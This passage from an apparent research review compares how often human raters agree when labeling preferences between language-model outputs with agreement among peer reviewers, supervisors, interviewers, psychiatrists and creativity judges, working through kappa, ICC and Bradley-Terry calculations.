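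In the pilot for that study, Subasic and colleagues asked people which of two replies was more reasonable. They found that people struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about a single reply because they expected the comparison to add noise. Preference datasets are built from the same kind of comparison, and as models improve, more of the pairs will contain two reasonable answers.

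The AlpacaFarm figure compares one person with the majority of several others, so two individuals would agree at most 66% of the time. HelpSteer2's 0.389 is a weighted κ, so it isn't directly comparable to the unweighted 0.43 for research reports.

### Screening raters and discarding pairs

Researchers also influence agreement by choosing whose labels to count. The people who compared research reports first had to pass a test of 20 practice pairs by matching at least 80% of the answers the researchers had agreed on. The researchers also hid test pairs in the real work, and anyone who scored below 80% on them had to stop and retrain.

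Such a test can raise agreement without changing how anyone judges. Suppose half the candidates would match the authors' answers 90% of the time and half would match them 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Two candidates drawn at random would agree on 68% of pairs. About 96% of the better group would pass the test, but only 24% of the weaker group, so two people drawn from those who passed would agree on 76% of pairs.

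The extra agreement is worth having if the authors' answers are right, because the test has then removed worse judges and the labels are better. But if some of the answers reflect the authors' taste, the test has also removed competent people with different tastes, and the agreement rate overstates how far a new group of experts would agree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* states that the test should align raters' reading of the criteria rather than impose one correct taste. This aim is sensible, but a pass mark based on matching answers can't distinguish raters who misread the criteria from raters with different tastes.

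The same project had several other checks that probably raised agreement. Undecided raters followed a list of priorities, with answering the question first and good organization last. The team reviewed any batch with a κ below 0.4, pairs that someone had judged in under three minutes, and pairs on which raters reported low confidence. When an audit rejected a pair, new raters judged it. Many of these checks catch real carelessness, but the final κ of 0.43 is partly a result of reviewing batches below 0.4, so it doesn't show how often the same raters would have agreed without supervision.

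Screening raters doesn't always increase agreement. OpenAI screened the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data but not a second group, and the second group agreed more often, by almost five percentage points. That gap is larger than the reported margins of error, about 1.5 points for each group. The two groups may have judged different answers, so the gap isn't evidence that screening lowers agreement. But it does mean that we can't correct for screening by subtracting a few points from the agreement rate in every study that used it.

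Discarding items that raters disagree on predictably raises the agreement rate. Wang and colleagues dropped every item on which all three raters gave different labels, since it had no majority. If we recompute agreement on the remaining items, it rises from 57% to 62%. The higher figure accurately describes the released data, but a reader could easily mistake it for the rate at which people agree on the task. Wang and colleagues report the rate before this step, which is more useful. However, they also had internal experts review a sample of each rater's work in every batch, and they discarded all of a rater's labels for the batch if less than 75% of the sample passed.

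A rater's agreement with a settled answer can also be mistaken for agreement between people. To test AI judges, Wang and colleagues had three experts label and cross-check 152 items from Social Arena. A single ordinary rater matched the experts' label 84% of the time, far above the 57% agreement between people. If raters are right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them should agree on about 71% of items, so comparing raters with a checked label instead of with each other explains only part of the gap. The 152 items were probably easier than the rest, or the raters were more careful with them.

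### The range, and whether it has changed

The evidence suggests that two people choosing between two written answers agree roughly 63% to 80% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.25 to 0.6. Most projects that collected training labels fall in the lower two-thirds of that range. Figures close to 80% usually come from comparing very unequal models or leaving out ties. When the two outputs come from nearly equal systems, agreement can drop below 60%, as it did for the videos. Agreement among the designers in TASTE was about as low.

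In the study by Jin and colleagues, the language model DeepSeek V2.5 agreed with one of the students on 90% of the pairs, while the other students agreed with that student on 79% and 80%.

The table shows no trend in agreement over time, although the models have improved a great deal since 2022. Researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed about 73% of the time, the InstructGPT contractors 73% in 2022, and the experts who compared research reports 71% in 2026. Other studies from the same years found much higher or lower agreement. Jin and colleagues put the usual range in earlier work at 60% to 75%, and newer figures fall both above and below it.

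A real change in agreement could easily be hidden here by effects that offset each other. Better models produce fewer answers with obvious faults, which should make pairs harder to tell apart and lower agreement. But some projects have also hired people with more relevant training and given them longer instructions, which should raise it. Separating these effects would require giving the same raters, under the same instructions, pairs of answers from 2022 and pairs from 2026. None of the studies in the table did this.

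## How often do people agree in psychology's rating studies?

Experts who judge scientific papers, grant proposals, employees and patients often agree with each other no more than people who compare language-model outputs do, and sometimes less. A publication, a salary or a course of treatment can therefore depend on which expert someone happens to get.

### Papers and grant proposals

Journals usually send a manuscript to two or more researchers, who review it separately. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how well these reviewers agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.34, so about a third of the variance in scores came from differences between manuscripts.

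Some studies reported κ instead, and their mean was 0.17. Bornmann and colleagues read this as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would produce, which overstates the agreement. If reviewers recommended accepting half the manuscripts, a κ of 0.17 would mean 58.5% agreement, 8.5 percentage points above chance.

The mean ICC of 0.34 probably overstates agreement at an ordinary journal. Studies with fewer manuscripts reported higher ICCs, and so did studies that didn't describe the reviewers' rating scale. These two features explained 86.6% of the variation between studies. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the first pattern to publication bias, since a small study that finds poor agreement may never be published. Small studies may also have come from narrow fields whose reviewers share more assumptions. The mean was 0.23 when calculated with a method that gives large studies much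 more weight.

Reviewers of grant proposals agree about as little. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analyzed 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Outside experts wrote 23,414 reviews of these proposals, with scores from 0 to 100. The ICC was 0.26. Since the scores had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, two reviewers of the same proposal typically differed by about 19 points (root-mean-square), compared with about 22 for reviewers of different proposals.

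The ICC ranged from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. An ICC depends on how much the proposals differ as well as on how closely reviewers agree, so a field with clearer standards can still have a lower ICC. In one of Mutz and colleagues' models, the natural and social sciences had nearly the same ICC (0.21 and 0.23), although reviewers agreed more closely in the natural sciences, where their errors had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with about 16 in the social sciences. The ICC was no lower in the social sciences because the proposals' average scores were more spread out.

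Editors may create some of the disagreement deliberately, by pairing a specialist with a generalist so that each notices what the other misses. Bornmann and colleagues cite one researcher's view that very high agreement means some reviewers are redundant. This is a good reason not to treat all disagreement as error, but it doesn't help an author whose paper has only two reviewers.

### Employees and job applicants

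Supervisors agree more about their employees than reviewers do about manuscripts. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined earlier studies and found a mean correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of an employee's overall performance. An employee's peers appeared to agree less than supervisors did. For every aspect of performance, ratings by two different people were less consistent with each other than ratings by the same person.

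*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the correlation higher, at 0.65 across 132 samples, using a method that keeps a few very large samples from dominating the average. The correlation was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and the paper advises against using a single average for all jobs. Supervisors have an advantage over reviewers because they may watch someone work for months. They may also have discussed the employee with each other, which would raise agreement without necessarily making their ratings more accurate.

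In job interviews, agreement depends heavily on the procedure. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) reports a 1995 analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman that covered 111 studies. Reliability averaged 0.37 when interviewers saw candidates one at a time and could ask whatever they liked, and 0.59 when they followed a highly structured procedure.

Interviewers also agree more when they sit in the same room. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a later analysis with a total sample of 32,428, found a mean reliability of 0.74 for panel interviews and 0.44 for separate interviews by different people. Members of a panel hear the same answers, so if a candidate has a bad morning, they all see it. In separate interviews, the candidate may do badly in one and well in the other, which lowers agreement. Panel members may also pick up hints of each other's opinions, such as a change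 in tone.

The lower figure is the right one for an employer who wants to know how a candidate would do on another day with another interviewer. The panel is more like rating language-model answers in one respect, because two people who judge the same pair of answers read the same words.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

The field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American manual of mental disorders, used the more demanding test of diagnosis, in which two clinicians interview each patient on separate occasions. The trials took place at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada. The clinicians did not know any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a computerized checklist of symptoms.

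*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that agreement varied widely by disorder. Among adults, κ was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It was 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression, 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder and about zero for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression. Agreement on the same diagnosis could also differ greatly between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, κ was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

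Raw agreement would have been misleading for these diagnoses. At the Houston site, κ was 0.69 for PTSD, which clinicians diagnosed in about 42% of patients, and 0.34 for borderline personality disorder, diagnosed in about 8%. These figures imply raw agreement of about 85% for PTSD and 90% for borderline personality disorder. The less reliable diagnosis has higher raw agreement because it is rarer, as with the omissions in PrivacyAlign. When one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other did too about 82% of the time, compared with only about 39% for borderline personality disorder.

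Many of the Houston patients met the criteria for several disorders, which may explain part of the low agreement on depression. One clinician might diagnose a patient with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes the same symptoms to PTSD alone. They would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three diagnoses. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that the criteria for major depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

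Other studies of diagnosis have found much higher agreement. Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, combined 93 studies and found mean κ values from 0.60 to 0.73 for the main groups of disorders. The lowest mean was for PTSD, which had been one of the most reliable diagnoses in the DSM-5 trials. The studies behind each average varied so much that the averages are of little use for predicting agreement in a particular clinic.

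Differences in design probably explain some of this variation. In reliability trials for the previous edition of the manual, two clinicians often watched the same videotaped interview, and the patients were carefully selected. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, κ for one common disorder was 0.89 when a second rater listened to a recording of the interview and 0.69 when the patients had a second interview.

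Clinicians can disagree even when they have identical information. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) sent written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Each doctor read one or two of the nine cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis, or one from the same group, about 55% of the time. The agreement expected by chance was 13%, and Krippendorff's α was 0.48. Doctors most often missed the reference diagnosis on the four cases that described schizophrenia or a related disorder, so an easier set of cases would have produced higher agreement.

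Boberg and colleagues also point out that standards for describing agreement have loosened. In the 1970s, leading researchers called κ values satisfactory only if they were above 0.7. Researchers in the DSM-5 trials called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

### Underwriters and judges

In *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that organizations badly underestimate how much their experts disagree. Some of their evidence comes from an insurance company where many underwriters priced the same realistic cases, as Kahneman explains in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between underwriters was 55%. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer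 was 10%.

If two underwriters price a policy at $10,000 on average, a 55% difference means that one charges about $7,250 and the other about $12,750. This is a serious problem for the company, which loses business when it charges too much and loses money when it charges too little. The book also describes a study of criminal sentencing in which, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

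We can't convert these differences into an ICC without knowing how much the cases varied. If judges' sentences for the same case follow a bell curve, an average difference of 3.5 years means a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. The ICC would be 0.48 if the average sentences for different cases had a standard deviation of three years, but 0.79 if that standard deviation were six years. A small percentage difference can also be misleading, because the ICC may still be low. The typical gap of 19 points between Austrian grant reviewers was only 23% of the average score of 82, compared with 55% for the underwriters, yet the reviewers' ICC was just 0.26.

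### One scale for all of them

For the other studies, we can estimate how often raters would agree on a choice between two items. Suppose two raters score both items in a pair, and each prefers the one with the higher score. The gap that one rater sees between the items correlates with the gap that the other rater sees, and this correlation equals the ICC. If the scores follow a bell curve and the pairs are random, the two raters prefer the same item with probability

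A = 1/2 + arcsin(ICC) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. An ICC of 0.5 gives 67%, and an ICC of 0.34 gives 61%. The formula also works for a correlation between two supervisors' ratings.

For diagnoses, we can use the earlier formula for two equally common labels, κ = 2A − 1, which also roughly works for α.

An ICC for graded scores is not directly comparable with a κ for preferences, so these conversions are necessary. An ICC of 0.34 gives 61% agreement on pairs, which is a κ of 0.22. The κ is lower because a choice between two items does not record the size of the gap between them.

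| What people judged | What the raters shared | Published figure | Agreement on a balanced two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | Same manuscript | ICC 0.23 to 0.34 | 57% to 61% |
| Austrian grant proposals | Same proposal | ICC 0.26 | 58% |
| Applicants, unstructured interviews | Same applicant, separate interviews | 0.37 | 62% |
| Applicants, highly structured interviews | Same applicant, separate interviews | 0.59 | 70% |
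| Applicants, panel interviews | Same interview | 0.74 | 77% |
| Employees, by supervisors | Same employee | 0.52 to 0.65 | 67% to 73% |
| Major depression | Same patient, separate interviews | κ 0.28 | 64% |
| PTSD | Same patient, separate interviews | κ 0.67 | 84% |
| Written psychiatric cases | Same text | α 0.48 | 74% |
| Language-model answers | Same pair of answers | 63% to 80% raw agreement | 63% to 80% |

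On this scale, people who compare language-model answers agree more often than we would expect from reviewers of papers and proposals, and about as often as supervisors and interviewers. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because a reviewer's harshness lowers the ICC when different people review different manuscripts, but cancels out when one person compares two. The correction is probably small, though. If harshness and leniency made up a third of the Austrian reviewers' error, their figure would rise only from 58% to 61%.

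The selection of pairs matters more. The formula assumes random pairs, but developers choose which answers to compare, and this choice can move agreement from below 60% to above 90%, as we have seen. So we shouldn't use the formula to infer that preference raters with 73% agreement have an ICC of 0.66. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that preference labels are unusually unreliable. Qualified people who give an overall judgment of complicated work often disagree this much, even when someone's career depends on the result.

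### What raised agreement, and what didn't

The best evidence for improving agreement comes from job interviews. *The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) lists 15 ways of adding structure. For example, interviewers can ask every candidate the same questions and rate each answer separately instead of forming one overall impression. They can also use an anchored scale, which describes what each score means. For a question about handling conflict, a 1 might mean that the candidate gives no example, and a 5 that they describe a real dispute and how it ended. The paper cites 12 meta-analyses that consistently favor structured interviews.

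Researchers usually combine these methods, so it is hard to say which matters most. The interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined used about six of the 15 on average. Asking the same questions probably helps most when interviewers work separately, since panel members hear the same answers anyway. But *Employment Interview Reliability* notes that highly structured interviews by separate interviewers were less reliable than expected.

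Structured interviews also predicted job performance better. Judge and colleagues report that scores from structured interviews had a correlation of 0.31 with later performance, against 0.23 for unstructured ones. If structure only reduced random error, the correlation should grow with the square root of reliability. Raising reliability from 0.37 to 0.59 would then raise the correlation from 0.23 to 0.29, close to the observed 0.31. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the extra agreement was real signal.

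Averaging several independent ratings is a more predictable remedy. If one rating has a reliability of ICC, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. The Austrian Science Fund obtained 2.82 reviews per proposal on average, which raised reliability from 0.26 for one review to about 0.50 for the average. Progress is slow after that, and the fund would need 12 reviews per proposal to reach 0.8.

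The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Interviewers who discuss a candidate before scoring may agree more, but their average score then contains less independent information than the formula implies. Levashina and colleagues found that only 4% of the interviews they examined had a stated rule against discussing candidates between interviews.

Having the same people judge many items may raise reliability more than adding reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial in which a few paid experts each read every proposal in their own specialty. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the applicants was 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. The system may explain only part of this, because an applicant's record may be easier to judge than a research plan. But a reader who has seen all the proposals can compare them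 directly, while an ordinary reviewer has to guess what other reviewers mean by a score of 80.

Bornmann and colleagues found that hiding authors' names from reviewers had no detectable effect on agreement. The evidence is thin because only 3 of the 44 results they analyzed came from journals known to do this, and reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. Detailed criteria weren't enough to produce high agreement in psychiatric diagnosis either. Clinicians in the DSM-5 trials had written definitions and a checklist for major depression, but κ was still 0.28. A checklist can get two clinicians to look for the same symptoms, but they still have to decide whether a veteran with insomnia and anxiety has depression, PTSD or both.

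## Does agreement fall as the task gets harder to judge?

Two pieces of work can be hard to compare because they are almost equally good, like two polished summaries of the same short post, or because the rater lacks the knowledge or time to see that one is much better. For example, a long proof with an error on page nine may look as sound as a correct one. Agreement reliably falls when the two pieces are close in quality, but it is less predictable when the work is hard to check. People can agree almost perfectly about technical work if they only have to answer factual questions about it.

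### What closeness does by itself

The formula that reward models use to predict choices, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, also tells us how much agreement to expect on close pairs. If one response is better than another by d points, a share p = 1 / (1 + e^−d) of raters prefer it, and two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The same raters then produce very different agreement rates on different pairs:

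| Quality difference (d) | Raters who prefer the better response | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Someone who saw only the 53% would think these raters were close to guessing, even though they agree 91% of the time when the difference is larger. A low agreement rate may therefore reflect the choice of pairs more than the ability of the judges. An average can hide this effect. If half the pairs have a difference of 0.5 and half have a difference of 3, overall agreement is 72%, which seems ordinary for a preference dataset.

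Agreement also understates raters' accuracy on close pairs. With a difference of 0.5, a rater picks the better response 62% of the time, 12 percentage points above chance. But two such raters agree only 3 points more often than chance, because agreement depends on the square of each rater's advantage over chance. With a thousand votes on such a pair, the better response would almost certainly win.

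The formula can't distinguish the two kinds of difficulty, because d measures the quality difference relative to the raters' own inconsistency. Raters who are rushed or lack the expertise for the task choose more randomly, which has the same effect on d as making the responses more alike. If a tight deadline doubled the raters' random error, a pair with a d of 2 would now have a d of 1, and agreement would fall from 79% to 61%. Telling the two apart requires studies in which one changes and the other stays roughly the same.

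### The 2020 summarization study

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or about 35 words. Judges chose the summary that would better convey the post to someone who couldn't read it. Every comparison involved a post and two very short summaries, so comparisons differed more in how close the summaries were than in how much work they took to check.

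The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same model, trained by OpenAI with reinforcement learning. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest, which were between a human-written summary and one from a model that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. If all the pairs within each group had differed equally in quality, these rates would correspond to Bradley–Terry differences of about 1.2 and 2.1.

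The real effect of closeness may be larger than these 15 percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, and close pairs probably produced more of those.

Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers had discussed the comparisons. Discussion probably wouldn't have changed fixed differences in taste, so many of the original disagreements must have come from something one researcher could point out to another. For example, in one post from the study, a man nervous about his first ever date mentions that he once had a girlfriend for three years but never went on dates with her. The human-written summary calls it his "first date after 3 years in a relationship", while a model's summary calls it his first ever date. A judge who had skimmed the post might like the extra detail in the human summary, then change their mind when a colleague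 explained what it got wrong.

But discussion can also create agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two raters are each right on 75% of pairs and make independent mistakes. They agree on 62.5% of pairs. If they then discuss every pair and one always gives way, they agree on 100%, but they are still right on only 75%. People give way because a colleague is senior or sounds sure, or because they want to move on.

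People change their answers more easily on subjects they know less well. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to reconsider 151 cases where they and a language model disagreed about whether part of a research report was relevant. The experts could often see the model's reasons. They firmly kept their own answer only about 15% to 17% of the time, and otherwise either switched or called the difference subjective. They switched significantly more often on questions from their general field than on questions they had written themselves. Some of those switches were probably corrections, but an agreement rate would count a mistaken switch the same way.

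A better test of discussion would have two separate pairs of researchers discuss the same comparisons. If discussion uncovers real mistakes, the two pairs should usually reach the same verdict, but if one person in each pair is just giving way, the pairs will match no more often than two individuals would. Without such a test, agreement measured before discussion is the safer figure. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, reports agreement from before discussion because later figures would measure its annotators' consensus rather than the reliability of their scoring guide.

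### Closeness in newer studies

If we call a pair close because raters split on it, the finding that raters split on close pairs is circular. Some newer studies avoid this by measuring closeness separately from agreement.

*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight people choose which of two captions better matched its image. The two captions had often received very different ratings earlier, and any two people made the same choice 95% of the time on average. In every pair, the majority chose the caption with the higher earlier rating.

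*ReFigBench* (2026) covers a wider range of differences. People compared two AI attempts to rebuild a scientific figure as an editable PowerPoint slide, and software scored each attempt. When the scores were less than two points apart, people who had a preference chose the higher-scoring attempt 46.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the scores were two to five points apart, the rate was 58.2%. The overall rate was 72.4%, which implies a rate of about 80% for differences of more than five points.

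This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures agreement between people and software. When two scores are nearly equal, the software may rank the pair wrongly, and people could agree with each other while disagreeing with it. But people had no clear preference in 30% of the comparisons, so many of the pairs probably were close.

Hwang and colleagues measured agreement between people directly. Five experts ranked machine-written research reports, three at a time. They agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two best systems, and on 73.1% between the best and the worst. This is about what the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but the 600 comparisons were spread over 15 pairings of six systems, or about 40 per pairing, so chance could account for much of the difference.

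Ties also lower these rates, because the study counts a disagreement whenever only one expert declares a tie. Hwang and colleagues state that giving half credit in such cases would raise agreement across all six systems from 55.0% to 82.9%. But half credit couldn't raise it above 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts had opposite preferences in only about 17% of comparisons, and in most of the comparisons counted as disagreements, one expert declared a tie while the other had a preference.

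### Does technical work lower agreement?

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports that expert raters agreed more about law and science than about daily life and the arts. κ was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life, and 0.35 for the arts. On a balanced choice between two reports, that means about 75% agreement for law and 67% for the arts. If specialized knowledge were the main obstacle to agreement, we would expect raters to agree more about everyday subjects than about law or science.

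The paper attributes the pattern to subjectivity, since claims about law or science are easier to verify. This seems plausible, because every careful reader has a reason to mark down a report that misstates what a regulation requires, while two reports on a painter can both be accurate and still appeal to different readers. The project deliberately kept pairs close in quality, but the arts pairs may have been closer than the law pairs, which would produce the same pattern. Higher agreement about law also doesn't mean the raters were right, since people can share a mistake about a subject they find difficult.

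Agreement seems to depend more on the form of the question than on the technical depth of the work. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks and breaks each judgment into specific checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a given tolerance or a required field is present. Human raters with relevant expertise gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time. Roughly 70% of the verdicts were passes, but that imbalance alone would produce only about 58% agreement by chance.

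Professionals agree much less when they have to give an overall preference. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work products from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time, even though their first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. In a follow-up, other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, and they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings.

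Lists of factual checks should not replace every preference, because somebody still has to choose the checks and decide how much each one counts, and people may disagree about that as much as about the finished work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found in early trials that a deliverable could satisfy a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They therefore asked for an overall judgment of whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

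The projects in that study came from freelancers, who took a median of 11.5 hours to complete them. Evaluators had 20 or 30 minutes for each judgment, but they agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI system's work was at least as good as the freelancer's.

Agreement was high mainly because the AI systems did badly. The best of them matched the freelancer on only 2.5% of projects, and evaluators can quickly reject a corrupted video or half a floor plan. Two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time, so the high agreement doesn't show that evaluators could reliably recognize the few acceptable deliverables.

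When evaluators compared two AI systems' attempts at the same project, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. Part of the drop comes from giving them three options, which makes chance agreement less likely. If they used the options equally often, 56.9% corresponds to a κ of about 0.35, or 68% agreement on a balanced choice between two options. That 68% is close to the experts' rate in *GDPval*, although those experts spent several times as long.

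This doesn't show that extra time is useless, because the two studies used different work, raters and questions. A better test would give two comparable groups of raters the same pairs, with 20 minutes for one group and two hours for the other. Extra time should help when one deliverable has a hidden fault that a patient reader could find. It should help less when both are sound, and could lower agreement if raters in a hurry all choose the one with the more attractive cover page.

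### Will agreement drop as models improve?

Better answers alone shouldn't affect agreement, because if every answer improves by one point, the differences between answers stay the same. Agreement should drop if better models also produce answers closer together in quality.

There are good reasons to expect agreement to fall as the task gets harder to judge. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, and many requests leave little room for improvement once the reply is correct, as with converting miles to kilometers. Subasic and colleagues found that raters couldn't consistently rank two reasonable replies, and concluded that people tend to see a reply as either reasonable or not, with few degrees in between.

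Different companies' models can also give very similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output. Their study doesn't show that answers have become more alike over time. Two similar answers can still differ greatly in quality if one contains a crucial mistake, but a rater comparing two metaphors that both describe time as a river has little basis for preferring one.

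The best evidence of a change over time comes from one project, *Llama 2* (2023). Meta collected over a million comparisons in batches and updated the model between batches. Annotators marked each preference on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". As the model improved, they marked more pairs as nearly tied.

Choices were more predictable when people marked a stronger preference. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of the choices marked "significantly better", but only 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". Meta also reports that people agreed with each other more often on clearly different pairs. These findings suggest that agreement on new pairs probably fell during the project, although raters may also have become more cautious with practice.

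Across the projects discussed earlier, agreement doesn't fall as the task gets harder to judge. But developers can keep agreement high by comparing a new model with an old one or by pairing a model's best answers with its worst. Annotators could still agree less on harder tasks when they compare two answers from the same up-to-date model.

Agreement should change differently when evaluators compare AI work with human work. In the *Remote Labor Index*, evaluators agreed so often because the AI systems' work was far worse than the freelancers'. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and the Bradley–Terry model also predicts a fall as AI work approaches the human standard. If AI work then became clearly better than the freelancers', agreement should rise again, provided that the evaluators could still tell which was better.

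## Do experts agree with each other more than lay raters do?

Experts usually agree with each other more than lay raters do when both judge the same work. But few studies compare the two groups directly, and in several fields experts agree with each other no more often than the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT did.

An early comparison for language models comes from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four short texts written by a model. In one task, the texts continued a passage of fiction, and the best was the most positive and happy. In the other, they summarized a Reddit post. For 100 sets of texts in each task, the paper compares the choices of hired labelers with those of two of the researchers:

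| Who chose | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

After correction for chance, the researchers' rates correspond to about 75% agreement on a balanced choice between two options. The labelers' rates correspond to 59% for continuations and 64% for summaries. The figures involving researchers have margins of error of about five points, so chance can't easily explain the gap.

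The researchers were experts in the task rather than in fiction or Reddit. They had written the instructions and about 100 example comparisons, so they had a good idea of what they meant by "best", while the labelers were mostly freelancers working to a fast turnaround. Even so, the researchers disagreed with each other on almost 40% of their choices, and Ziegler and colleagues admit that they found it hard to label consistently when every summary had some fault.

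### Noisier judges or different standards

Lay raters might agree less because they have the same standards as experts but apply them carelessly. If so, we can predict how often an expert and a lay rater should agree. The amount above chance should be the square root of the product of the two groups' own amounts above chance. For the happiest continuation, this gives

0.25 + √(0.13 × 0.37) = 0.47,

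or 47%. The real figure was 44%, well within the margin of error, so the labelers could have been noisier versions of the researchers.

For the summaries, the same calculation predicts 52%, but researchers and labelers agreed only 38% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other more than they agreed with the researchers, so they probably had a standard of their own. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labelers may have checked whether a summary copied sentences from the post, as a quick way to make sure it was accurate.

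Hiring more labelers would help with carelessness but not with a difference in standards. Creativity research has a clear example of such a difference. Psychologists often measure creativity with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed in the 1980s. Experts independently rate a set of poems, collages or stories, using their own sense of what is creative instead of written criteria. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, tested whether cheaper raters could replace the experts. They had students write 205 science-fiction haiku, in ten minutes each, and asked 10 published poets and 106 other students to rate them.

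The poets agreed with each other more than the students did. For a panel of ten, reliability was 0.80 among the poets and 0.58 among the students. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that means about 0.29 for one poet and 0.12 for one student. Two poets would then agree on which of two random poems was more creative about 59% of the time, and two students about 54%. A single poet's rating was about as reliable as a single journal reviewer's.

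Averaging the ratings of over a hundred students mostly cancels out individual quirks, so the students' average rating had a reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the ten poets. If both groups had been measuring the same thing, their averages could have correlated at up to √(0.94 × 0.83) = 0.88. The actual correlation was 0.22, which suggests that the students shared an idea of what makes a poem creative, but that it was mostly different from the poets' idea.

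Experts and novices aren't always this far apart. In one study, their ratings of students' short stories correlated at 0.71, although the novices were again less consistent. Kaufman and colleagues also describe Amabile's early work on collages by young girls, in which artists' ratings correlated at 0.65 with those of art teachers and 0.44 with those of psychologists. In another of Amabile's studies, 14 people with no training in art rated 20 collages with a panel reliability of 0.93, which implies about 0.49 for one person, well above the figure for a published poet judging haiku. The collages may have differed more from each other than the haiku did, but lay people clearly can agree about creative work. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, conclude that novices may be poor raters and that people with some experience in a field may be an acceptable compromise.

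This conclusion depends on Kaufman and colleagues' assumption that experts are the final arbiters of creativity in their field, which makes students wrong by definition when they disagree with poets. That assumption is reasonable if we want to know which poems a poetry magazine would print, but less so if we want to know which poems students would enjoy.

### When the person concerned can also be asked

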